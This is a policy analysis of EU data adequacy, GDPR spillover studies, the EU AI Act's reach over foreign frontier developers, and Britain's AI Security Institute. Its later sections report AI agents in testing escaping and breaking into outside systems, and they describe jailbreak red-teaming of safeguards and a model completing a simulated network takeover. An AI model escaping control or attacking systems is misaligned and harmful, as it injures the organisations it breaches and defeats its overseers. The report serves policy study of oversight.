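These changes are modest. A bill from the previous government would also have freed many companies from appointing a data protection officer and keeping full records of how they use data, but it lapsed when that government called the 2024 election. The 2025 Act kept those duties. Both governments said they wanted to keep adequacy, which probably helped keep the changes small, though its effect is hard to separate from that of ordinary politics.

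The Commission extended the 2021 decisions by six months to study the new Act. It renewed both on 19 December 2025, one under the GDPR and the other for police and criminal justice data (Wahl, 2026, *Commission Renewed Adequacy Decisions for Data Transfers to the UK*). The new decisions run until 27 December 2031 and can be renewed, according to the European Commission. The Commission must monitor British law, and it can suspend or repeal a decision early if protection falls below the EU's standard.

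Mc Cullagh writes in *EU–UK Data Adequacy Decisions Renewed* that the renewal removes the immediate risk of disruption to trade, public services and police cooperation. It also means Britain could loosen its law somewhat without losing the flow of data from the EU. It is less clear whether Britain could loosen it again, because the Commission will compare British law as it stands in 2031 with the EU's, and several small changes can add up to a large one.

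The benefit to companies depends on where their customers are. Suppose a lender in Leeds approves loans by computer. It can use the new freedom for British applicants. If it also lends to people in Ireland, Article 3(2) makes those loans subject to the EU's stricter rule on automated decisions, so the lender must either run two procedures or use the stricter one for everybody. Adequacy does not remove the duties under Article 3(2), because it concerns the transfer of data.

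### Japan: extra rules for European data

Japan kept its own law, the Act on the Protection of Personal Information, and its regulator added Supplementary Rules for data from Europe. These rules bind any Japanese company that receives personal data from the EU under the adequacy decision of January 2019. Japan and the EU recognised each other's data protection laws at the same time.

The rules fill gaps in Japanese law. The law did not treat sexual orientation or trade union membership as sensitive, so the rules require companies to treat them that way in European records. The law also gave people no right to see data that a company would delete within six months, and the rules gave Europeans that right. The rules also restrict sending European data from Japan to a third country.

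Two standards therefore apply within the same company. A company in Osaka with customer records from Munich and Kobe must either know where each record came from or treat them all as European. In the worked example, D, the cost of keeping two versions, corresponds to the cost of labelling the records. That cost should be small for a company that gets all its European data from one subsidiary, but it could be much larger for one that has merged its databases.

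The gap between the two standards has since narrowed. Japan amended its law in 2020 and, from April 2022, dropped the six-month exception for everyone. The timing fits a de jure Brussels effect but does not prove one.

Japan's approach protects a lighter regime better than Britain's does, because the Japanese legislature can leave the domestic rules unchanged while the Supplementary Rules satisfy the Commission. The approach seems harder to apply to frontier models. A company can label records that came from Europe and apply the stricter rules only to those, but a developer usually sells the same model in Tokyo and Munich. A government could require extra tests only for models bound for Europe, but the results would also describe the models sold at home.

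### Did companies adopt the GDPR worldwide?

Google and Facebook announced new privacy policies in spring 2018 and applied them to users everywhere. Many commentators treated this as proof of a de facto Brussels effect. *Cost-Based California Effects* (Frankenreiter, 2022) examined whether other companies did the same, using the privacy policies of 693 websites, collected every week from November 2017 to October 2019. The study's working title, *The Missing "California Effect" in Data Privacy Law*, reflected its finding that the effect was missing.

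Of the 693 sites, 357 were popular American sites run by companies outside the EU, and the rest were German and British sites or European versions of foreign ones. Half of the American sites rewrote at least a tenth of their policy between April and July 2018, so the GDPR clearly had some influence. But much of the new text applied only to Europeans. Pinterest showed everyone the same policy, which listed rights to see, correct and delete data under the words "If you're an EEA user". Amazon changed its European policies and left the American one as it was, and so did WhatsApp, even though Facebook owned it.

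Researchers then read the policies of 246 sites, 150 of them American, and checked each for nine things the GDPR requires. By October 2018, 52 of the American sites met most of the nine for European users, but only 10 did for American users. The average score was 2.98 for Europeans and 1.23 for Americans.

Frankenreiter also tested whether some companies chose a single policy to avoid the cost of keeping two. If so, larger sites should have been more likely to keep two, since they can spread the fixed cost over more users. But among the 70 American sites that strengthened their policies, the larger ones were more likely to use one policy for everyone, and the share of visitors from the EU made no clear difference. Dating and adult sites, whose customers have reason to want privacy, were also more likely to use one policy. This suggests that some companies gained from offering the stricter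 terms at home, either because customers liked them or because the companies hoped to prevent American regulation. In the worked example, h would be negative for these companies.

A company that extends protection for such reasons can also withdraw it. Airbnb told American users in April 2018 that they could ask it to erase their data, but in January 2019 it limited full deletion to "certain jurisdictions". Facebook, despite its worldwide policy, switched on facial recognition automatically for users outside the EU.

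Kevin Davis and Florencia Marotta-Wurgler reached a more favourable conclusion about the GDPR's reach. They compared the policies of 177 firms and found that 75 percent used identical wording for European and American residents, according to NYU Law's *Catching Spills* (2024). Identical wording does not guarantee identical rights, as Pinterest's policy shows, so the 75 percent figure probably overstates how many firms treated the two groups alike. Their stronger finding is that a physical presence in the EU was the best predictor of GDPR-style protection for Americans. Marotta-Wurgler suggests that European colleagues persuade the American office to take the law seriously. Bradford's five conditions do not include this mechanism.

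In a far larger study, Peukert and colleagues counted the outside domains that 110,706 websites contacted between May 2017 and November 2018. When a page loads, it often contacts outside servers that supply advertising, video or visitor statistics, and these servers can collect data about the visitor. The table shows how the number of domains changed immediately after the GDPR took effect.

| Website's location | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Outside domains | Outside domains that set cookies |
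|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU | Outside the EU | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Outside the EU | EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Outside the EU | Outside the EU | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The last row is the evidence for a Brussels effect. Sites with no legal duty to change also contacted fewer outside domains, but the fall was less than a third as large as at European sites with European audiences. They had contacted about 15 outside domains each, and the average fell by about a third of one domain. By November it was well above its level before the GDPR. The number of cookies fell more durably at the sites the law covered. At the other sites it had returned to its earlier level by the autumn, before falling again at all sites.

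The GDPR could have influenced every group of websites, so the study cannot firmly prove that the law caused the change. The researchers did check some other explanations. The fall was much sharper in May than after Facebook's Cambridge Analytica scandal in March, and there was no significant change on piracy sites, whose operators are unlikely to worry about data protection law.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A company can restrict a right to Europeans by adding a sentence to its policy, but to restrict an advertising tool to visitors from outside Europe, it has to build and maintain two versions of a page. Frankenreiter acknowledges that a study of policies would miss changes in advertising tools. The samples also differ, since his American sites came mostly from the country's 500 most visited, while the fall in outside domains in the other study came mainly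 from less popular sites. Those sites may have found it easier to drop a supplier than to work out whether the law applied to them. He also tested whether a site gave Americans most of what the GDPR requires, and a site could drop one advertising partner and still fall far short of that.

Neither study supports the claim that companies generally adopted the GDPR worldwide. Most companies that could cheaply separate Europeans from everyone else did so. AI developers can similarly offer different features in Europe or release models there later, and data protection law is one reason some models have reached Europe late. The exceptions are a minority, but they matter for AI because four of the five biggest online companies chose a single worldwide policy, and frontier developers are more like those companies than like the average website.

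### Storage, computing and venture capital

The GDPR changed how much data European firms keep. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) used a large cloud provider's records to compare EU firms with American firms in the same industry and with similar earlier use of the cloud. The 37,304 firms included manufacturers and shops as well as software companies. Before the GDPR, the two groups followed similar trends. Two years after it took effect, EU firms stored 26 percent less data and did 15 percent less computing than the American trend would have predicted. These are relative figures, so a European firm's storage may still have grown, but more slowly.

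To estimate the cost, the researchers worked out how much more expensive data would have to become for firms to cut back that much. The increase was 22 percent on average and 28 percent for software firms. This increase had little effect on total costs because storing data is a small part of what most firms spend. Production costs rose by about 0.6 percent in software, 0.2 percent in services and 0.1 percent in manufacturing, which came to €18.1 billion a year across the EU firms in those industries. The estimate excludes effects on innovation and the value of the extra privacy.

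The European firms in the study used only European data centres, and the simplest explanation for the 15 percent fall in their computing is that they kept less data and so had less to process. The study cannot show whether work left Europe, because it deliberately excluded firms that used data centres in both Europe and North America, which could most easily have moved their data out of Europe.

Venture capital reacted more strongly. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared deals in the EU, the United States and the rest of the world from 2014 to 2019. After the law took effect, European ventures made fewer deals and raised less money than ventures elsewhere, especially if they were young, worked with data or sold to consumers. The size of the effect is uncertain. An early 2018 version of the paper,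 with only a few months of data from after the change, estimated 17.6 percent fewer deals and 39.6 percent less money per deal than in the United States, according to MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding*. AdExchanger reported the published result as a 36 percent fall in investment relative to other countries.

Such comparisons can exaggerate the loss. If an American fund moves $10 million from a start-up in Berlin to one in Boston, Europe loses $10 million, but the gap between Europe and America widens by $20 million. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, suggests that some money did move this way. It found that American investors made fewer deals in the EU and shifted towards ventures closer to home, though they partly made up for the drop by joining deals that European investors led. In a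 later version, Jin and colleagues also found that Americans less often led European deals or invested alone.

This movement of capital is the closest any of these studies comes to showing relocation. None of them tracked a company, a laboratory or a group of engineers moving from Europe to another country. They also cannot count the founders who started a company in Boston rather than Berlin because of the GDPR.

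A simpler reason why the GDPR might hurt European start-ups without driving them abroad is that they must comply with it sooner than their foreign rivals. A young company in Berlin must comply from its first customer, while a rival in Boston can grow for years before it has a European one. Moving to Boston would not free the Berlin company from the law if it still wanted German customers.

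## The EU AI Act: what it demands of models built elsewhere

For general-purpose models, the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) has no equivalent of the GDPR's adequacy decisions. The Commission assesses each developer and its models, not the law of the country where the developer works. A government outside the EU therefore cannot end its laboratories' access to Europe by loosening its own AI rules, or reduce their European paperwork by tightening them.

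### How a foreign model comes under the Act

Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A company does this when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even if it charges nothing (see the definitions in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the law firm Osborne Clarke's 2026 marked-up copy of the current Act). The Act therefore applies to a California company that trains its model in Texas and sells access to a bank in Lisbon.

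A developer can avoid the Act by keeping its model out of Europe. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, if a developer clearly rules out use in the EU but another company builds the model into a product for Europeans anyway, the duties fall on the other company.

The heaviest duties apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. This category covers models with "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes a model has if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (additions and multiplications, for example). A common rule of thumb estimates this number by multiplying the model's parameters, the values it learns in training, by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, it is trained on, and then by six. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold, but doubling the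 tokens would raise the total to 1.2 × 10^25 and put the model above it. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach the threshold in about 29 days. The threshold is the same whichever country the cluster is in.

The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Developers plan their computing budgets in advance, so the two weeks can start before training ends. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and it can change the threshold itself without the full legislative process.

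### The duties

Before launch, a developer from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative established in the EU. The representative checks that the required documents exist, keeps a copy for ten years and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The role resembles that of the only representative under REACH. Unusually, a representative with reason to believe the developer is breaking the Act must resign and tell the AI Office why.

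Every developer of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office on request. The developer must also write a guide for companies that build products on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Recital 106 is meant to extend the copyright duty to training done outside the EU. Developers who release a model's weights (its learned parameters) under a free and open licence are exempt from some of these duties, but the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

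Article 55 adds four duties for the developer of a model with systemic risk. The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The developer must also assess and mitigate systemic risks "at Union level", including risks that stem from the model's development. It must report serious incidents, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Finally, it must protect the model and the hardware the model runs on against attack.

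These duties took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into compliance, so a missing training summary for a model from 2024 is not yet a breach.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 is short and may leave developers unsure how much testing is enough. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, is more detailed. It has chapters on transparency and copyright for all developers and a longer one on safety and security for those whose models carry systemic risk.

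Under the safety chapter, a developer writes a safety framework that defines levels of risk and the precautions for each. Before releasing a model in the EU, it sends the AI Office a report on the model's risks and test results. It may go ahead with development, release or use only if it finds the risks acceptable. The developer also has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

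The Commission's list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but no Chinese developers. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act binds signatories and non-signatories alike. A signatory can point to the Code to show that it complies, while Meta, which refused to sign, has to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The Commission must also take a developer's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. A company that refuses to sign therefore has more freedom in how it complies but less certainty that it has done enough.

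### Powers and fines since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) summarises. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or order its withdrawal.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators ask for access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, and for any access the developer's own employees have. The Commission can make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did. In an urgent case, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is initial evidence of a breach.

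The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. For such a developer, the maximum fine would equal 15 percent of a year's European revenue if it earned 20 percent of its turnover in Europe. If it earned only 5 percent there, the fine would equal 60 percent of that revenue, and the developer might prefer to leave the European market.

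The EU's power to enforce the Act against foreign developers depends on its control of access to the European market. The Commission can fine a developer with no European office and, if the developer does not pay, stop it from selling the model in Europe. But the developer can refuse to hand over its weights, and the Commission cannot send inspectors to San Francisco without permission.

The Commission's capacity to use these powers is less certain. Pisonero Hernández, writing for the news agency Agence Europe, reports that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts supports them and can formally alert the Office to a dangerous model, and the Office has appointed an Oxford computer scientist as its lead scientific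 adviser. Forty people may be enough to supervise a handful of frontier developers that cooperate, but they are a small team for contesting a developer's own test results on several models at once.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The pause that the Commission was considering in 2025 never took effect for these models. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed many of the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It did not change the compute threshold, the four duties in Article 55 or the 3 percent fine.

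The main change for a frontier developer is that the AI Office now has sole responsibility for supervising most products the developer builds on its own models, such as chatbots. The developer therefore deals with one regulator instead of authorities in up to 27 countries. The AI Office also has stronger powers over these products. It can inspect premises, order a company to keep data and charge it for the cost of an investigation that finds a breach. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover on a company that does not cooperate.

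The Omnibus also gave the Commission the job of judging whether a code of practice is good enough, after hearing the opinion of a board of national representatives. The AI Office and the board used to do this together.

### Which duties can a developer meet for Europe alone?

A country with lighter rules benefits from the EU AI Act only if its laboratories extend their compliance measures to customers at home. That depends on whether they can comply for EU customers alone, which varies a good deal between the Act's duties.

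| Duty | Can the developer meet it for Europe alone? |
|---|---|
| Appointing a representative, notifying the Commission | Yes |
| Technical documentation | Yes, though it describes the model everyone uses |
| Public training summary | It only has to exist for models sold in the EU, but anyone can read it |
| Incident reports | Yes for the report; the monitoring behind it usually covers all users |
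| Evaluation | No, if the developer sells the same model everywhere |
| Protecting the weights | No, because a thief can steal any copy |
| Mitigation through training | No, short of making a second version of the model |
| Mitigation through filters and account checks | Yes |

In the worked example, evaluation and security are part of F, the fixed cost of selling abroad. If testers find that a model can help design a pathogen, that finding applies in the US as well as the EU. Securing the model's weights in a Dublin data centre would achieve little if there were an unsecured copy in Iowa.

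A developer can still release a model at home before evaluating it for Europe, because the European evaluation only has to be complete before the European launch. It could release the model at home in March, test it over the spring and launch it in Europe in June. Customers at home would have used an untested model for three months.

Filters are the easiest safeguard to vary by region. Developers often run a separate program that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones, and they can switch it on for European accounts only. This would probably satisfy the Act for some risks, such as a chatbot that manipulates its users, because the filter would protect Europeans. It would do little against biological weapons, because an attacker could use an American account and the resulting disease could still reach Europe. A Commission official could argue that only a worldwide filter mitigates that risk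 "at Union level", though no court has ruled on this.

There is good evidence that the big developers apply their safety frameworks to a model as a whole, not region by region. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which all set thresholds for a model's ability to automate AI research. The companies publish their results for each model. Anthropic, for example, reported that Claude Opus 4.5 could not fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, a result that cannot differ between markets.

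This is weaker evidence for a Brussels effect. All three companies published their first frameworks in 2023 or 2024, before the Code existed, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to write such frameworks. Most of this testing would probably continue if the EU repealed the Act. But the Act makes it harder to stop, because a company can drop a voluntary promise when a competitor pulls ahead, while one that sells in Europe must now have some adequate form of evaluation or risk a fine.

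Lighter rules at home therefore do little to free an exporter from these duties. It can go without meeting them in the months before it launches a model in Europe, and after that it can leave out elsewhere only the precautions that can be applied by region.

### Research and testing before release

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a developer puts a model on the market or into service. A laboratory can therefore train a model and run experiments on it without complying with the Act at each step. Article 2(6) separately exempts models and systems developed and used solely for scientific research. A university that trains a model to study how fruit flies walk would qualify, even if it used the model for years.

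The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act uses that phrase for deliberate trials outside the laboratory, such as a hospital trying out a diagnostic tool on patients before it goes on sale.

Despite these exemptions, regulators can learn about a model's early history if the developer later sells it in the EU. The developer must then document how it trained and tested the model. Under the Code, it must also report how it has used the model, including to develop other models.

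### Does the Act cover internal deployment?

The AI Act does not mention companies' internal use of their own models, whereas California's frontier AI law expressly covers its risks. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. A company might also keep its most capable model to itself permanently and use it to build the next one.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, has made the most detailed case that the Act applies anyway. Its *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), which summarises a memorandum by Pistillo, offers four readings of Article 2(1) that would support this.

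The most direct argument relies on the term "putting into service", which the Act defines as supplying an AI system for its first use, either to a customer or "for own use in the Union". If a developer gives its engineers in Dublin an unreleased coding agent (a system that writes and runs software by itself), it has arguably put that agent into service. Apollo also argues that giving staff a system for business use in the EU could count as placing it on the market.

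The other readings depend on who uses the system or its output. The Act covers "deployers", companies that use AI systems in their work, if they are based or located in the EU. Apollo suggests that this could include a foreign developer's European staff. The Act also covers foreign companies when people in the EU use their system's output. For example, an AI agent in San Francisco might write code that one of the company's employees in Paris uses.

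A developer could object that the duties for general-purpose models, including Article 55, do not start until it offers the model to others. Article 2(1)(a) mentions putting *systems* into service, but for general-purpose *models* it mentions only placing them on the market. A model is the trained network, and a system is a usable product built around it, with an interface and tools. Apollo replies that laboratories nearly always build a model into a system before their staff use it. Under Recital 97, a model that its developer has built into a system in this way counts as placed on the market.

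That reply is weaker than it looks, because Recital 97 also says the duties should not apply when a developer uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. A laboratory could say this describes an agent that runs its experiments. Someone defending Apollo's view could answer that an agent that writes most of the code for the company's next commercial model is essential to a product. Both readings are plausible, and a recital can only help interpret an article, not override it.

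Developers could argue that everything before a public release is development, and so falls under the research exemption in Article 2(8). Apollo reads the exemption as ending with any deployment, internal or external, so that it covers training and experiments but not 500 engineers using the model for their jobs. Apollo's reading fits the wording for AI systems, because Article 2(8) refers to putting them into service as well as selling them.

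Developers could also claim that automated AI research is exempt as scientific research under Article 2(6). Apollo notes that the exemption applies only if science is the *sole* purpose of both developing and using the model, and Recital 25 contrasts scientific research with research aimed at products. Apollo borrows a definition of scientific research from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which limits it to experiments under controlled conditions and in small quantities. By that standard, the exemption would cover a model deliberately trained to deceive so that researchers can study deception, but not an agent that helps build the next commercial model. Apollo acknowledges that the Commission could still choose a broader definition that includes research on the scale of the Large Hadron Collider.

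Apollo's argument seems strongest when a developer's European employees use the system, and much weaker when the model is used only in an American office. The reading based on output could in theory cover the second case too, since code from an internal agent may end up in a product that Europeans buy. But the Act would then apply to nearly every software company that uses AI anywhere, and a court might hesitate to go that far.

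If the Act covers internal deployment only when the model is used in the EU, a laboratory with a Dublin office could avoid the rule by denying that office access to unreleased models. The rule might then protect nobody, because the same model would still be running in San Francisco. It would also give laboratories a reason to keep their most advanced work, and the people who study its risks, outside the EU.

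### OpenAI and Anthropic: the first test

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' systems. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said that a Claude model had attacked three organisations. Neither incident arose from a product on sale in the EU.

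The companies voluntarily gave the AI Office some documents. The Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), cited in Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026). On 9 October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the Scientific Panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The panel was holding a special meeting that day on loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission. In a speech in Dublin five days later, Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

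Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies when an agent escapes during development. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays the arguments both sides gave to Euronews. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put such an agent into service, and said the law's drafters had not foreseen these escapes.

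An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing. But the official argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has EU customers. Euronews reports that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison helps explain why Europe might want such a rule, but it is weaker evidence that the Act contains one. Article 2(1)(a) applies only if a developer supplies a model, and a developer whose agent escapes has not supplied it to anyone. The Act's wording on output covers systems whose output people *use* in the EU, and the victims of a break-in are hardly using the agent's output. The exception for real-world testing does not fit well either, since neither company meant to run a trial on outside organisations.

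The Commission may have a better argument. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell other models in Europe, and for those models Article 55 already requires them to assess risks that stem from development. The Code they signed also covers a model's whole life, including the time before release. If a company later sells the model involved in an incident, or a closely related one, the Commission can ask how the company managed the risks during testing.

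The companies could respond that Article 2(8) excludes testing before release and that the Code cannot extend the law. They would have a strong case for any model they never release in the EU. For a model they do release there, the two articles can be reconciled, because the developer has no obligations during the test but must be able to show, once it releases the model, that it assessed the risks, including those the test revealed.

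The Commission can request information on weaker grounds than it needs to impose a fine. It can ask a provider for anything necessary to assess its compliance, and can fine the provider just for giving false or incomplete answers. Its requests may so have led providers to disclose details about testing in American laboratories, even if the Act never applied to the tests.

If the EU's courts accepted the official's argument, a laboratory anywhere could face European penalties for a test that caused harm in the EU, even if the test took place elsewhere and the model was never on sale in Europe. If the courts rejected the argument, the Act would cover only models sold in the EU, and the law of the laboratory's own country would govern the rest.

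Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers. As of 6 December, the Commission had opened no formal proceedings. Before fining either company, it would have to send preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a reply and show that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The company could then appeal to the Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

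## Britain: a state testing institute without a frontier AI statute

Britain has no statute aimed at frontier AI developers. A company can train a frontier model in London, use it for months on its own research and then release it without having to notify the government or share its safety test results. The government still knows a good deal about these models because it runs the AI Security Institute (AISI), whose specialists test them with the developers' consent. Several other governments have set up similar bodies, usually called safety institutes. Britain is the clearest example of a lighter regime for frontier AI because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and the neighbouring EU has stricter rules.

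### What British law covers

British regulators deal with AI mostly at the point of use. For example, the medicines regulator oversees software that reads medical scans, and the financial regulator oversees banks that use AI to decide on loans. A Foreign Office minister restated this policy in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a written answer from September. The rules apply wherever a model was trained, so they give developers no reason to choose or avoid Britain for training.

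This approach covers much less of what happens before release. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), British law puts most responsibility on organisations that use AI and little on those that design it. Regulators cannot test a system before its release or block it if they think the risks are unacceptable.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, still before Parliament, comes closest to changing this. It would extend cyber security rules to data centres and require companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours. But it protects computers and networks from attack, and a developer could comply without testing what its model can do.

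### The promised bill

Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes a bill that officials were reportedly drafting, which would have made the companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding. It would also have turned AISI, now part of a government department, into an arm's-length body with more independence from ministers.

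The government has never introduced that bill. When asked about AI legislation in the House of Lords in July 2026, a minister pointed to a "regulation for growth Bill" and to AISI's work, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Andy Burnham became prime minister that month and gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at cabinet meetings.

The same month, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. The chair of the science committee asked Narayan in a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), whether voluntary commitments were still enough and what duty companies had to report such incidents. Four days later the MP Alex Sobel presented a bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI. The government refused to support the bill but said it was exploring narrower measures on national security, according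 to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers, which published its own call for an AI bill on 14 September. The committee wanted duties that increase with risk, a ban on some uses, prior approval for some others and a single regulator able to punish companies. This law would be much broader than the one Labour had promised. The cases in its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), include sexual deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners and software that flags workers for discipline. Most of these involve the use of ordinary AI systems, and a law could address all of them without regulating frontier development.

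Narayan (2026) wrote to another committee chair on 23 September that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported that ministers were struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the parliamentary report most relevant to frontier developers. It lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. For instance, the government has no legal right of access to models and no power to halt a release. Companies do not have to report incidents or let anyone independent verify their safety claims. The committee also found too few controls on internal deployment, training and containment, the areas EU law covers least clearly.

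### Burnham puts a compact first

On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. He called for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain would pursue during its 2027 G20 presidency. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims. Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check the developers' work, and AI should benefit the public and be kept from people who would misuse it.

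When asked about a British AI bill, Burnham indicated that international principles should come first. The government has set no timetable for a bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The government hopes to agree the compact at a summit in November 2027, although Burnham accepted that governments might have to act before then.

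Agreement will be difficult without the United States, where many of the leading developers are based. Hours before Burnham proposed global standards at the United Nations in September, President Trump told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. An international agreement also does not by itself change British law, so waiting for the compact only postpones the legislation Parliament would have to pass to make it binding on Google DeepMind.

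### What the institute does

The government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when it hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It renamed the body the AI Security Institute in February 2025. A minister told MPs that the institute concentrated on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, rather than on bias or freedom of speech (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

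In a typical test before release, the developer gives AISI access to a nearly finished model. Specialists ask it questions about biology and chemistry whose answers would help someone build a weapon. They also give it hacking challenges and set it long tasks in a closed computer environment to see how far it gets without help. AISI reports its findings to the developer, which decides what to change and when to launch. The institute sometimes publishes a summary.

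AISI also red-teams safeguards, meaning its staff try to break the protections around a model. They look especially for a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the safeguards on almost any dangerous subject. Developers have given AISI unusual access for this. In 2025 Anthropic let the British and American institutes test prototypes of its filters and versions of its models with some protections removed. OpenAI said the same year that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

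AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one, but they still broke the safeguards of every system they tested.

The institute also funds outside research through its Alignment Project, which supports work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. The project began in July 2025 with £15 million from AISI and partners including Anthropic. The fund had grown to £27 million by February 2026, with OpenAI among the new contributors. Its first round supported 60 projects in eight countries. AISI has also released its main testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use free.

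In 2025 AISI reported an annual budget of £66 million and more than 100 technical staff, compared with the AI Office's 40 safety staff. In October 2026 the government promised AISI another £120 million, though HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not give the number of years. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release and attracting top technical staff despite paying less than private companies.

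### Testing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos

AISI took part in testing Claude Fable 5 before Anthropic launched it for general use in June 2026. British law did not require Anthropic to hand over the model, fix any problems AISI found or wait for AISI to finish. If AISI had concluded the model was too dangerous to release, it could have told Anthropic and alerted ministers, but neither AISI nor ministers had a power designed to stop such a launch.

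EU law required Anthropic to evaluate the model before selling it in Europe, but the Commission could not yet enforce that duty. In June Britain had no equally clear legal duty, but it did have a team that had tested the model.

AISI published more detail on Claude Mythos, a related model that Anthropic announced in April and gave only to selected organisations. The institute had built a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from exploring the network to taking it over. Mythos was the first model to complete all the steps, as *UK Technology Secretary*, a page by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier development, also notes. It did so in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no human defenders, so the test is weaker evidence of how the model would do against a well-guarded company.

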